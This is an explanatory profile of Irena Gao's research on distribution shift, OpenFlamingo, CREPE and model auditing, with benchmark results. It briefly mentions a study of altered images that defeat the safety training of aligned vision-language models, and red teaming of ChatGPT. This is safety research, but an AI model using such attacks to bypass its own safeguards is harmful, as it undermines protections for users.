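# Irena Gao's Research on Robustness, Vision-Language Models and Model Auditing

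## Education, collaborators and research path

Irena Gao is a machine learning researcher who trained at Stanford University and studies how AI models fail and how people can catch the failures. Gao's earliest work deals with models that lose accuracy when their data change. Gao then moved into models that combine images with text, and has co-written papers on building, testing and attacking them. Gao has also worked on finding faults in finished models, either by having people probe a vision system for mistakes or by using statistical tests that can reveal when a company serves a different model from the one it advertises. Gao wrote all of these papers with collaborators, and two of them have twenty or more authors.

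### Basic terms

Researchers usually test a model on examples from the same source as its training data. A difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use is called a distribution shift, and it can make the model perform worse. For example, a distribution shift occurs when dictation software trained on newsreaders in a quiet studio is used in a kitchen with the extractor fan on.

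A domain is a source of data with its own characteristics. For an app that reads shopping receipts, each supermarket chain is a domain because its receipts have their own layout and typeface. If the developers train the app on receipts from four chains, new receipts from those chains are in-distribution test data, and receipts from a fifth chain are out-of-distribution. The app may read receipts from the four chains well and those from the fifth badly, and the developers won't know until someone uses it on a receipt from the fifth chain.

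A vision-language model takes images and text as input and either produces text or matches images with text. For example, someone might give a text-producing model a photo of the inside of a fridge and ask what to cook.

In Gao's papers, an "aligned" model is one that its developers have tuned to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, such as a chatbot that will draft a firm letter to a landlord but won't write a threat. Elsewhere in AI safety, the word often has a broader meaning that includes whether a system's goals match those of the people it serves.

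An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model behave wrongly, such as a spam email that says "fr3e m0ney" to get past a filter. A distribution shift also changes a model's inputs, but nobody intends it to cause errors, as when noise from an extractor fan interferes with dictation software.

### Education and posts

Gao entered Stanford in 2018 and has spent nearly all of the documented career there. The main source is a version of Gao's CV from about April 2024. It lists a bachelor's degree in computer science with honors (2018–2023), with a thesis advised by Percy Liang, a master's degree in statistics (2021–2023), and a doctorate in computer science begun in 2023. The only doctoral adviser it lists is Carlos Guestrin, for a rotation, which is a trial period with a faculty member before a new student settles on a permanent supervisor.

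Gao's CV lists one post outside the university, a 2022 research internship at Microsoft Research under Marco Tulio Ribeiro. Gao is first author and Ribeiro last author on *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2023), which introduced a testing tool called AdaVision. The paper therefore probably came out of the internship, though the CV does not explicitly connect them.

Gao led sections of Stanford's introductory programming courses in 2019 and 2020, then assisted with its general artificial intelligence course in 2022 and 2023 and its natural language processing course in 2023. Four of the six reviewing jobs on Gao's CV were for workshops on distribution shift, with at least one each year from 2021 to 2023. So Gao was still interested in the subject in 2023, when most of Gao's new papers were about vision or vision-language models.

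The latest evidence of Gao's current role is Stanford University's faculty profile *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*, which shows courses for the 2025–26 academic year and lists Gao among Guestrin's advisees under "Doctoral (Program)". Gao is not listed under the separate headings for students whose dissertations Guestrin advises or co-advises. Gao was therefore a doctoral student at Stanford as of 2025–26, with Guestrin as an adviser of some kind, but the profile does not establish that Guestrin supervises the dissertation. A doctorate that began in 2023 could easily still be in progress in late 2026, but there seems to be no newer page that confirms this or announces a move.

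### A start in human-computer interaction

*Parallel Worlds* (2020), the earliest paper on Gao's CV, is about human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and work together through them, and is unrelated to distribution shift. It studies team viability, roughly a team's capacity to go on working together. According to its subtitle, the method is repeated initializations of the same team, meaning that the team starts over more than once. Mark Whiting is the first author and Michael Bernstein the last. Gao is second and is marked as an equal contributor with three other authors.

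None of these co-authors appears in Gao's later papers. AdaVision again involves people in its method, relying on human testers to find a vision model's errors.

### Collaborators

Author order is a rough guide to who did what. In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior researcher, while an asterisk marks people who contributed equally. The eight papers on Gao's CV look like this:

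| Year | Paper | Gao's place among the authors | Last author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Parallel Worlds* | Second, equal with three others | Michael Bernstein |
| 2021 | *WILDS* | In the middle of more than twenty | Percy Liang |
| 2022 | *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* | Fourth, equal with the three before | Percy Liang |
| 2023 | *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* | Joint first, with Shiori Sagawa | Percy Liang |
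| 2023 | *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* | First of four | Marco Tulio Ribeiro |
| 2023 | *CREPE* | Fifth of six | Ranjay Krishna |
| 2023 | *OpenFlamingo* | Joint first, with Anas Awadalla | Ludwig Schmidt |
| 2023 | *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* | Fifth of eleven | Ludwig Schmidt |

Over two years, Gao moved up the author lists of papers on distribution shift. Gao was one of many authors on WILDS, a benchmark (a fixed set of data, tasks and scoring rules for comparing methods). A year later, Gao shared equal credit with three others for its extension, and a year after that was joint first author on the study of targeted augmentations, which are deliberate alterations to training examples.

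These three papers come from the circle around Liang, an associate professor of computer science at Stanford who directs its Center for Research on Foundation Models. The circle was interested in the subject before Gao began publishing with it. Sagawa, a former doctoral student of Liang's who is now a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote a 2020 paper with Pang Wei Koh, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Liang on training neural networks to perform well in the worst case when the mix of groups in the data shifts. Those four and Gao wrote the targeted augmentations paper three years later.

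Koh is the most frequent co-author, appearing on five of the eight papers: all three on distribution shift, OpenFlamingo (an open framework for training vision-language models), and the study of attacks on aligned models. The last two were also co-written with a different senior figure, Ludwig Schmidt, and with Awadalla, and Gabriel Ilharco also worked on OpenFlamingo.

Gao's step from Liang's circle to Schmidt's was between researchers who already knew one another's work, though their topics look far apart. Sagawa, Koh, Liang and Schmidt wrote *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) with five others. The paper studies the strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. Sagawa and Koh then both joined OpenFlamingo. Gao probably came to vision-language models through colleagues from the research on distribution shift, although author lists can only suggest this.

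Ilharco also worked on both AdaVision, as second author, and OpenFlamingo. Gao, Awadalla, Koh and Schmidt worked on both OpenFlamingo and the study of attacks, whose first author was Nicholas Carlini. *CREPE*, which tests whether vision-language models recognize how the parts of a scene fit together, shares no author except Gao with the other seven papers.

Gao worked in smaller teams after 2023. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, all at Stanford, wrote *Model Equality Testing* (2025), with Gao as first author. One coauthor had advised Gao's undergraduate thesis and the other Gao's doctoral rotation. Guestrin is a professor of computer science who previously held posts at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon University and Apple. Stanford HAI's *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin* reports that Guestrin was appointed to lead the Stanford AI Lab. An earlier version of *Model Equality Testing* (2024) acknowledges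 members of both Guestrin's lab and Liang's lab, P-Lambda.

The subject is new for Gao but related to the older work. An inference API is a service that runs a model on the provider's computers and returns only its output, so a customer cannot see whether the provider has altered the model. Gao and colleagues treat this as a statistical problem of testing whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. The papers on distribution shift studied fixed models on changing data, whereas here the prompts stay the same and the model may have changed. One of the paper's examples is HELM, a benchmark from Liang and colleagues that evaluates models through services of this kind. If a provider has compressed a model to save money, HELM may evaluate a weaker model than the one it is meant to measure.

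### Papers under the same name

An online database of computer science authors credits *Irena Gao* with at least 14 papers between 2016 and 2025, which is more than the CV and the 2025 paper account for. Part of the gap is double counting, because the database lists the study of attacks on aligned models both as a preprint and as a conference paper. Four titles are left over:

- *Using the Social Network Internet of Things to Mitigate Public Mass Shootings* (2016)
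- *Fair Matching in Dynamic Kidney Exchange* (2019)
- *Effect of Confidence Indicators on Trust in AI-Generated Profiles* (2020)
- *Red Teaming ChatGPT in Medicine to Yield Real-World Insights on Model Behavior* (2025)

The database entry gives no affiliations for the four papers, and two researchers can easily share a name. Some of the matches are more plausible than others. The 2016 paper appeared two years before Gao started at Stanford. The 2020 paper is a better match because it is in human-computer interaction, the field in which Gao published that same year. The medical paper came out after the CV's date, so its absence from the CV is not evidence against the match. Its subject, red teaming, or deliberately searching for a model's bad answers, would suit Gao's interests. Still, without an affiliation or a mention on one of Gao's own pages, none of the four can safely be counted as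 Gao's work.

### Public statements on AI risk and governance

Gao seems to have made no public statement on AI risk or governance, at least none that has reached the news or the well-known open letters. The largest recent occasion for one was a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies, supporting work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. Irena Gao is not among the named signatories in the copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, when 267 of the 1,134 signatures were anonymous. (Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed and left a comment, is a different person.) Little can be inferred from her absence, since the statement was for company employees and her only known industry job was the 2022 internship.

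Gao comes closest to commenting on governance in the 2025 paper, which she wrote with two coauthors. They ask whether a provider has modified a model and whether the service is changing over time, and write that "neither users nor regulators have a way to rigorously answer these questions" for themselves. They offer their test as a remedy and released it as a software package with a dataset of one million model outputs. The paper does not propose requiring providers to disclose changes.

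## Benchmarks and controlled experiments on distribution shift

Gao's first papers on AI measure how much accuracy models lose under distribution shift and test ways to recover it. The largest is *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications. At the time, researchers mostly tested models on artificial shifts, such as recolored digits, or photos shown to a model trained only on cartoons. *WILDS* argued that success on those shifts may not carry over to real ones. The team collected the datasets with specialists in other fields and presented the benchmark at a conference in 2021.

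### How WILDS works

Koh and colleagues treat data as a mixture of domains. Each domain d has its own distribution of examples, P_d. The training distribution is the weighted sum Σ q_d P_d, where q_d is the share of the data from domain d. A distribution shift is a change in these shares between training and testing.

If the test domains don't appear in training, the model has to generalize to unseen domains and is usually scored on its average performance there. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, though perhaps rarely, and the model is usually scored on its worst domain. In CivilComments, for example, models flag toxic online comments, and the domains are the demographic groups that a comment mentions. A model can do well on average and still keep flagging harmless comments that mention one group.

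Four of the ten datasets combine the two problems. In FMoW, for instance, a model learns from satellite images taken before 2013 and has to identify land use in images from 2016 onward. Its score is its accuracy in the world region where it performs worst.

Standard training gave lower scores out of distribution on all ten datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
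|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photo | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumor in tissue | Hospitals | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Identify a genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict lab results for molecules | Molecular structures | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in field photos | Places and times | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
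| CivilComments | Flag toxic comments | Groups mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Identify land use from satellites | Years and regions | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellites | Countries, urban or rural | Worst correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings | Reviewers | 10th-percentile accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | Complete code | Code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

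For CivilComments and Amazon, the in-distribution figure is an average over everyone, so the gap is between that average and the figure for the worst-served groups or users.

### Wildlife cameras and tumor slides

iWildCam has 203,029 photos from 323 motion-triggered cameras around the world. A model chooses among 182 labels, one of which is "empty". It trains on 243 cameras, and the out-of-distribution test uses 48 others. The background at a fixed camera hardly changes, so a model can learn that a certain clump of trees means impala, which is no help at the next camera.

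Accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Macro F1 is the average of separate scores for each species, which reflect both false alarms and missed animals, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. About a third of the photos are empty and common species fill many of the rest, so the loss in performance is probably concentrated in rare species, which are often the ones ecologists most need to track.

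Camelyon17 consists of small patches from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model predicts whether the center of a patch contains tumor. Half of the patches do, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Models trained on three hospitals averaged 93.2% on other patches from the same slides, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth as the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. Scores at the fifth hospital also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed.

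A gap like this could come from harder test data rather than from the shift. Wheat heads are difficult to pick out in a densely planted field, for example, so a detector may do badly in a region with dense planting even if it was trained there. The fairest check is to train a second model on the test domains and score both models on the same test data, but there are rarely enough labeled examples. For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues instead moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a good part of the gap does come from the shift. They ran no such check on iWildCam, where they had divided the cameras at random and expected the two sets to be about equally hard. They left measuring the exact size of that gap to future work.

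Koh and colleagues also left a dataset of New York police stops out of WILDS after the same kind of check. Models that predicted whether a stopped person would have a weapon did much worse for some racial groups than for others. Training specifically on those groups didn't help, so the researchers concluded that distribution shift was not the cause.

They also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust. CORAL and IRM push a model to treat domains alike, and Group DRO trains it to do better on the domain where it performs worst. The methods clearly helped only on CivilComments, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. On Camelyon17, all three did worse than standard training.

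### Adding unlabeled data

Labels are expensive, but hospitals and camera networks constantly collect unlabeled images. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such data could close the performance gap caused by distribution shift. It adds 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and keeps the labeled data and scoring the same, so new results remain comparable with old ones.

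The study compares standard training with three families of methods:

- **Domain-invariant methods** (CORAL and DANN) penalize a model if its internal representations of the training data differ from those of the unlabeled data.
- **Self-training methods** (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student) have a model label the new examples itself and then learn from its own labels.
- **Self-supervised methods** (SwAV for images and masked language modeling for text) first train on the unlabeled data with an invented task, such as guessing a hidden word, and move on to the real task afterwards.

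The methods outperformed standard training in only five of 35 method-dataset pairings. One of those gains, on CivilComments, was 0.3 points, well within the noise. The other four came from Noisy Student and SwAV on Camelyon17 and FMoW. SwAV did best, raising accuracy at Camelyon17's test hospital from 82.0% to 91.4%.

Faulty code is an unlikely explanation for the failures, because all but one of the image methods Sagawa and colleagues checked beat standard training on an older test of transfer from photos to sketches. The extra data was relevant, but the methods had no good substitute for its missing labels. When the researchers gave a standard model the true labels for the additional iWildCam photos, its macro F1 rose from 32.2 to 44.0.

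Much of the progress on Camelyon17 came from data augmentation, which alters training images so that a model learns to ignore the features that were changed. The alterations included random color changes, which imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Standard training scored 70.8% without augmentation and 82.0% with it.

### Targeted augmentations

Gao and Sagawa then studied which alterations help and why. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, divide the features of an input in two ways, by whether they vary between domains and by whether they help to predict the label across all domains. For wildlife photos, the division looks like this:

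| | Similar across domains | Varies between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Helps predict the label | Object features, such as the animal's shape | Robust features, such as the habitat |
| Doesn't help | Noise, such as which way the animal faces | Spurious features, such as two trees or three |

Habitat differs from camera to camera, but it also helps identify animals. Wild African elephants live in Kenyan savanna and not in Guatemalan forest, so a model should use habitat, especially when the animal is blurred or half hidden. Generic augmentations, such as flipping a photo, change only the noise. Domain-invariant augmentations randomize everything that varies between domains, including habitat. Targeted augmentations randomize the spurious features but preserve habitat.

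Spurious features have no real link to the label, but they can appear to predict it when there are few training domains. If the only camera with three trees in view is in an area with many elephants, the trees will appear to predict elephants. Photos from more cameras would correct this mistake, but more photos from the same cameras wouldn't.

### The linear-regression analysis

Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. Each domain has hidden robust and spurious attributes drawn from normal distributions, and each example contains noisy measurements of them. The label is a weighted sum of the object features and the domain's robust attributes, plus noise. The model trains on unlimited examples from each of D domains. The theorems concern its excess error, which is how much its average squared error on new domains exceeds that of the best possible linear model.

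The results all involve one quantity:

K = τ²γ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the attributes between domains, γ² is the ratio of that variance to the noise in the readings, and ‖β‖² measures how strongly the label depends on the robust attributes. K is the excess error of a model that ignores habitat.

- With domain-invariant augmentation, the expected excess error is exactly K, however many domains there are, because the model can no longer use the robust features.
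- With generic augmentation or none, it is at least K(1 − D/p), where p is the number of domain-dependent features and D is smaller than p. D domains reveal at most D directions in a space of p dimensions, and the model learns nothing about the others.
- With targeted augmentation, the bound on the error shrinks roughly as (log D)/D once D is large compared with the number of robust features. The model gives the spurious features zero weight, so it has far fewer dimensions to learn.

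The simulations in the paper use 5 robust features, 500 spurious ones and γ² = 10. With these settings and 250 training domains, the formulas give an excess error of at least half of K without augmentation and under 4% of K with targeted augmentation. The theorem that directly compares the two guarantees an advantage for targeted augmentation only between about 240 and 311 domains at these settings, but the simulated advantage extends well beyond that range.

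The theoretical guarantee for targeted augmentation covers at most one of the paper's three real datasets. It requires at least 29 training domains, even with a single robust feature. iWildCam has 243 training cameras, but Camelyon17 has only three training hospitals and the third dataset has nine training microphones. For those two, the theory gives a reason to try the method, but only experiments can show that it works.

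### Three augmentations and their scores

For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut the animal out of a photo and paste it onto an empty photo from a training camera that has also recorded that species. The new background has different trees but probably shows a similar habitat.

For Camelyon17, Gao and her coauthors use stain color jitter, an existing technique that estimates how much of each dye a pixel contains, randomly varies the amounts and converts the result back into an image. This changes the colors but preserves the shapes of the cells.

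They assembled the third dataset, BirdCalls, from published recordings. It has 4,897 five-second clips of 31 bird species, from 12 microphones in the northeastern United States, Hawaii and the Amazon. They turn each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of sound, and paste the bird's call onto a birdless recording from the same region, so local insects and rain stay in the background. They also vary the spectrogram's colors to imitate different microphone settings.

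The out-of-distribution scores were:

| Dataset | Measure | No augmentation | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 30.2 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 65.2 | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls | Macro F1 | 27.8 | 31.8 | 37.8 |

The gains over the best other method range from 3.2 to 15.2 points. A 2022 workshop version by Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, reported similar gains of 3.2 and 14.4 points on the two WILDS datasets.

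The 15.2-point gain on Camelyon17 is less surprising in light of earlier work. Koh and colleagues had already noted that specialized stain augmentation could close the gap on a closely related dataset, and they had set up a separate leaderboard track for such techniques. On this dataset, the 2023 paper mainly contributes an explanation of why the technique works. SwAV had also scored slightly higher, at 91.4%, but unlike stain color jitter, it needed unlabeled images from the test hospital.

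The 2023 iWildCam comparison has a different weakness. The animal cutouts rely on MegaDetector, an animal detector trained on a large body of outside data, and most of the competing methods didn't use it. Koh and colleagues had also left it out of their baselines, partly because its training data isn't public.

### Knowing which features are spurious

The method works only if someone can identify the spurious features and alter them without changing the rest. Gao and colleagues tested one way of violating this condition by pasting animals and bird calls onto backgrounds from any habitat. Scores fell from 36.5 to 34.7 on iWildCam and from 37.8 to 33.7 on BirdCalls but stayed above those for no augmentation, so ignoring habitat removed only part of the gain. Damaging the object itself seems to be worse. CutMix, a generic method that splices images together, can mix up cell shapes on tumor slides,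 and it scored 60.9% on Camelyon17, compared with 65.2% for no augmentation.

The knowledge can also be fairly crude. iWildCam has no habitat labels, so the method assumes that cameras that recorded the same species are in similar habitats. Pasting animals only within the same country gave nearly the same score, 36.7.

Wildlife photos are an easy case, though, because anyone can tell the animal from the background. Less familiar fields require more specialized knowledge. *Connect Later* (2024) presents a general method and applies it to astronomy. A researcher picks a feature on which the training and target data differ, estimates its distribution in the target data and alters the training examples to match. Choosing how to alter them depends on knowledge of the field. *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024), which uses the same framework,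 acknowledges that designing an alteration for each shift may be difficult and require an expert. AdaVision, which uses human testers, could help researchers pick the feature.

Gao and colleagues suggested that future methods might learn the augmentations automatically. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed one such method, and *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed it into another later that year. Both methods use the Fourier transform to split an image into amplitudes, which carry much of its overall style, and phases, which preserve much of its structure. D-GAP mixes the amplitudes of a training image with those of an image from the target domain, most strongly at the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. It then blends in some of the target image's pixels to restore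 detail.

D-GAP beat generic methods by 2.1 points on iWildCam, 4.2 on Camelyon17 and 5.6 on BirdCalls, and also beat the hand-designed augmentations. It works without an expert but requires unlabeled images from the place where the model will be used, so it can't prepare a model for a hospital that hasn't supplied any slides.

### Later results with pretrained models

The scores above come from networks that are small by current standards, and the original finding still replicates on such networks. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran the standard Camelyon17 setup and reported 96.6% in-distribution, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals.

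In an early test of how large pretrained models handle distribution shift, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI had pretrained on images and text from the internet. Pretraining nearly closed the gap on Camelyon17, where CLIP scored 96.0% at the test hospital without targeted augmentation, more than the small network scored with it. Targeted augmentation added 1.1 points. Much of the gap remained on iWildCam, where the augmentation raised CLIP's out-of-distribution score from 43.5 to 45.5, still well below the in-distribution score of 56.6.

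This makes recent WILDS scores hard to compare. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports results for models trained from scratch on both datasets to exclude the influence of pretraining. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) applies classifiers to features from a pretrained pathology model and warns that the results are not a standard leaderboard entry.

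Specialized pretrained models for pathology are still sensitive to which hospital an image came from. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve such models in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*. The models were consistently more robust than older networks but still lost accuracy when test data were unlike the training data, and mid-sized models were as robust as larger ones. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) suggests a cause. All ten models in that study strongly encode which medical center an image came from, and classifiers built on them tend to confuse different cancers from the same center.

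Stain color jitter randomizes only color, so it may miss other spurious features. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) notes that centers differ in their scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols as well as their stains. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 pathology models, none of which was fully robust. Standardizing the stain colors and then correcting the models' representations for differences between centers didn't eliminate the drop in performance.

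*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP does poorly on the wildlife-camera benchmark iWildCam without task-specific training and much better after fine-tuning. CLIP dates from 2021, so this result is weak evidence about the newest vision-language models. But *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes new locations as a persistent difficulty and warns that tests on familiar cameras substantially overstate accuracy.

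*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that testing models on unseen cameras has drifted from what ecologists need, which is a model that keeps working over the life of a deployment. A benchmark for that would test models on the same cameras over time, whereas iWildCam's main test uses new ones.

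## Building, testing and attacking vision-language models

CLIP can match a photo with a caption, but it can't write a caption or answer a question. In 2023 Gao helped connect CLIP to language models to build models that can do both. Gao also worked on a test of how well CLIP and similar models understand captions, and on a study of how easily an altered image can defeat the safety training of models that write text.

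### How OpenFlamingo works

DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) takes a sequence of images and text and continues it with more text. It can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but DeepMind kept its weights, training data and code private. In March 2023, *Announcing OpenFlamingo* (Awadalla and Gao, 2023) introduced an open reproduction. Three months later, *OpenFlamingo v2* (Awadalla and Gao, 2023) introduced five new models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, built on language models with less restrictive licenses than Meta's LLaMA. The technical report, *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023), covers these five models.

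Most of each model is frozen, meaning that training leaves it unchanged. An image passes through the model in four steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into vectors, one for each small patch.
2. A small trainable network condenses them into a shorter list.
3. Cross-attention layers, which the team inserted into a pretrained language model, bring the image into the text. For each word, a layer compares the word's vector with the image vectors and adds in a weighted average of them, with the most weight on those that match best.
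4. The language model predicts the next word.

Training adjusts the condensing network and the cross-attention layers. The 3B models have a cross-attention layer at every layer of the language model, and the 9B model has one at every fourth. Each word can draw directly only on the last image before it, so information from earlier images has to reach it through the text in between.

Flamingo's training data weren't public, so the team used open substitutes. LAION-2B, with two billion web images and their short descriptions, replaced a private set of over a billion. Multimodal C4, with 101 million sequences of web text and images, replaced DeepMind's set of 43 million. The models trained on 120 million examples from LAION-2B and about 60 million from Multimodal C4. The team used CLIP to remove images that had little to do with the text beside them, which discarded about 43% of the Multimodal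 C4 sequences. A stricter filter would have discarded 89% and left mostly sequences with a single image, which would have prepared the models poorly for prompts with many images.

A user teaches the finished model a task by putting worked examples in the prompt. Someone sorting secondhand mugs might show it four photos, each followed by "chipped" or "intact", and then a fifth photo without a label. The model continues the pattern by labeling the fifth photo, and its weights don't change.

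### OpenFlamingo's scores and limits

Gao and colleagues tested the models on seven datasets with 0 to 32 examples in the prompt. The models averaged 80–89% of the scores of the corresponding Flamingo models when the examples were training images similar to the test image. With randomly chosen examples, the two 9B models compare like this:

| Dataset | Task | Flamingo, no examples | OpenFlamingo, no examples | Flamingo, 32 examples | OpenFlamingo, 32 examples |
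|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Captions | 79.4 | 79.5 | 106.3 | 99.5 |
| Flickr-30K | Captions | 61.5 | 59.5 | 72.8 | 61.3 |
| VQAv2 | Questions | 51.8 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 53.3 |
| OK-VQA | Questions that need outside knowledge | 44.7 | 37.8 | 51.0 | 42.4 |
| TextVQA | Questions about text in images | 31.8 | 24.2 | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| VizWiz | Questions from blind people | 28.8 | 27.5 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
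| HatefulMemes | Detecting hateful memes | 57.0 | 51.6 | 63.5 | 53.8 |

Caption scores measure similarity to human captions and can exceed 100. Question scores are accuracies, and guessing would score 50 on HatefulMemes. The "No examples" prompts still contain two examples with their images removed.

OpenFlamingo averages about 92% of Flamingo's score when given no examples and 87% when given 32, so it gains less from examples than Flamingo does. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because a typical sequence in OpenFlamingo's training data has only two images. On the HatefulMemes benchmark, OpenFlamingo does barely better than guessing.

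Choosing similar examples for the prompt raised the HatefulMemes score with 32 examples to 73.6 but lowered the Flickr-30K score with four examples from 65.8 to 52.2. The model had started copying details from the captions in its prompt. For example, it captioned a photo of a white dog with a yellow toy as a yellow dog in a leafy yard with a green squeak toy.

The 9B model was also bad at counting, scoring 30.5% on questions with numerical answers and 70.6% on yes-or-no questions. It sometimes gave answers that were too long for the scoring rule, or described the main object when the question was about something else. The 4B models often did worse than the 3B ones. One likely reason is that the team had frozen the randomly initialized vectors for two special markers, which show where an image sits and where its text ends. In a smaller test model, freezing them cut accuracy on VQAv2 from 17.6%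 to 5.5%.

The models had no safety training, and Gao and colleagues warned that they might produce inappropriate or inaccurate text.

Other groups soon used OpenFlamingo to build assistants such as Otter and Multimodal-GPT. *Leveraging OpenFlamingo for Multimodal Embedding Analysis of C2C Car Parts Data* (2025) later applied it to car parts. OpenFlamingo's models are now mainly of historical interest, because companies release their own open-weight vision-language models. One is Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a 2026 model from Alibaba that matches images with text. It is about the size of the largest OpenFlamingo model, and researchers can run it on a single GPU.

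### CREPE

*CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models that match images with text understand how the parts of a scene relate to each other. A caption can contain all the right words and still be wrong, for example if it says the mug is in the spoon when the spoon is in the mug.

The benchmark uses Visual Genome, a collection of images with labels for objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Ma and colleagues call each labeled item an atom and a linked group of atoms, such as "wet umbrella", a compound. Each test gives a model an image, its true caption and several wrong captions that differ slightly from it. The score, Recall@1, is how often the model ranks the true caption first.

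One half of CREPE tests new combinations of known parts. Ma and colleagues searched the captions in three training datasets (CC-12M, YFCC-15M and LAION-400M) for atoms, such as "wet" and "umbrella", and compounds, such as "wet umbrella". They then compared each model's scores on two groups of test captions. In the first group, every compound had appeared in the model's training data. In the second, every atom had appeared but at least one compound hadn't.

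They ran this test on seven CLIP-style models. When the wrong captions had one atom replaced, Recall@1 fell by 3–6% on unseen compounds for models trained on the two smaller datasets. For models trained on LAION-400M, it fell by at least 6%, and by 9.4% at worst. People made no errors on either group. The models trained on less data had much lower scores to begin with, so their smaller drops don't necessarily indicate better understanding.

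These figures come from the published version. The preprint, Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022), *CREPE*, reports a drop of up to 12%, and 183,855 wrong captions in the other half of the benchmark instead of 278,730. For some kinds of wrong caption, it also reports strong correlations between how well models classify ordinary photos and how well they do on long captions, while the published version reports almost none.

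The other half tests longer captions, with 4 to 12 atoms. The researchers took connected groups of labels from each image and had GPT-3 turn most of them into captions. They made wrong captions by replacing an atom, swapping two atoms or adding a negation. They also tested more models, including OpenAI's own CLIP models. At four atoms, the models did much better than chance. As captions grew longer, scores fell close to chance on swapped atoms and below chance on replaced ones. Results for negation were less regular. Neither larger models nor larger training datasets clearly helped with longer captions.

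Human checkers judged that only about 70% of the swapped and negated captions were wrong as intended, so even a perfect model would lose points. Ma and colleagues argued that this doesn't undermine the main result, because faulty captions could explain the decline only if they became more common as captions got longer.

### Later evidence on compositional understanding

Researchers soon found that models could pass tests like CREPE without understanding the image. *SugarCrepe* (2023), which Ma and CREPE's senior author, Ranjay Krishna, co-wrote, showed that wrong captions made with the methods of CREPE and a similar benchmark were often less sensible and fluent than true ones. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks and placed CREPE among the six with the largest gap between the plausibility a language model assigned to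 true captions and to wrong ones. On SugarCrepe, a model that never saw the images scored 82.4%, against 72.9% for CLIP, but they didn't report such a score for CREPE. Such shortcuts make a benchmark easier, so they cast more doubt on high scores than on the low ones Ma and colleagues found.

Another criticism is that scoring rules can understate a model's ability. It mostly concerns Winoground, a benchmark whose items each have two images and two captions made of the same words. Under the usual rule, a model passes an item only if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other, and each caption scores higher with its own image. Random scores would pass 1/6 of the time. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) require only that the two correct pairings have a higher total score than the two wrong ones, which random scores would achieve half the time. OpenAI's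 GPT-4.1 scored 69.75 under the usual rule and 91.38 with their method. The human estimate of 85.5 comes from the stricter rule, so comparing it with 91.38 favors the model.

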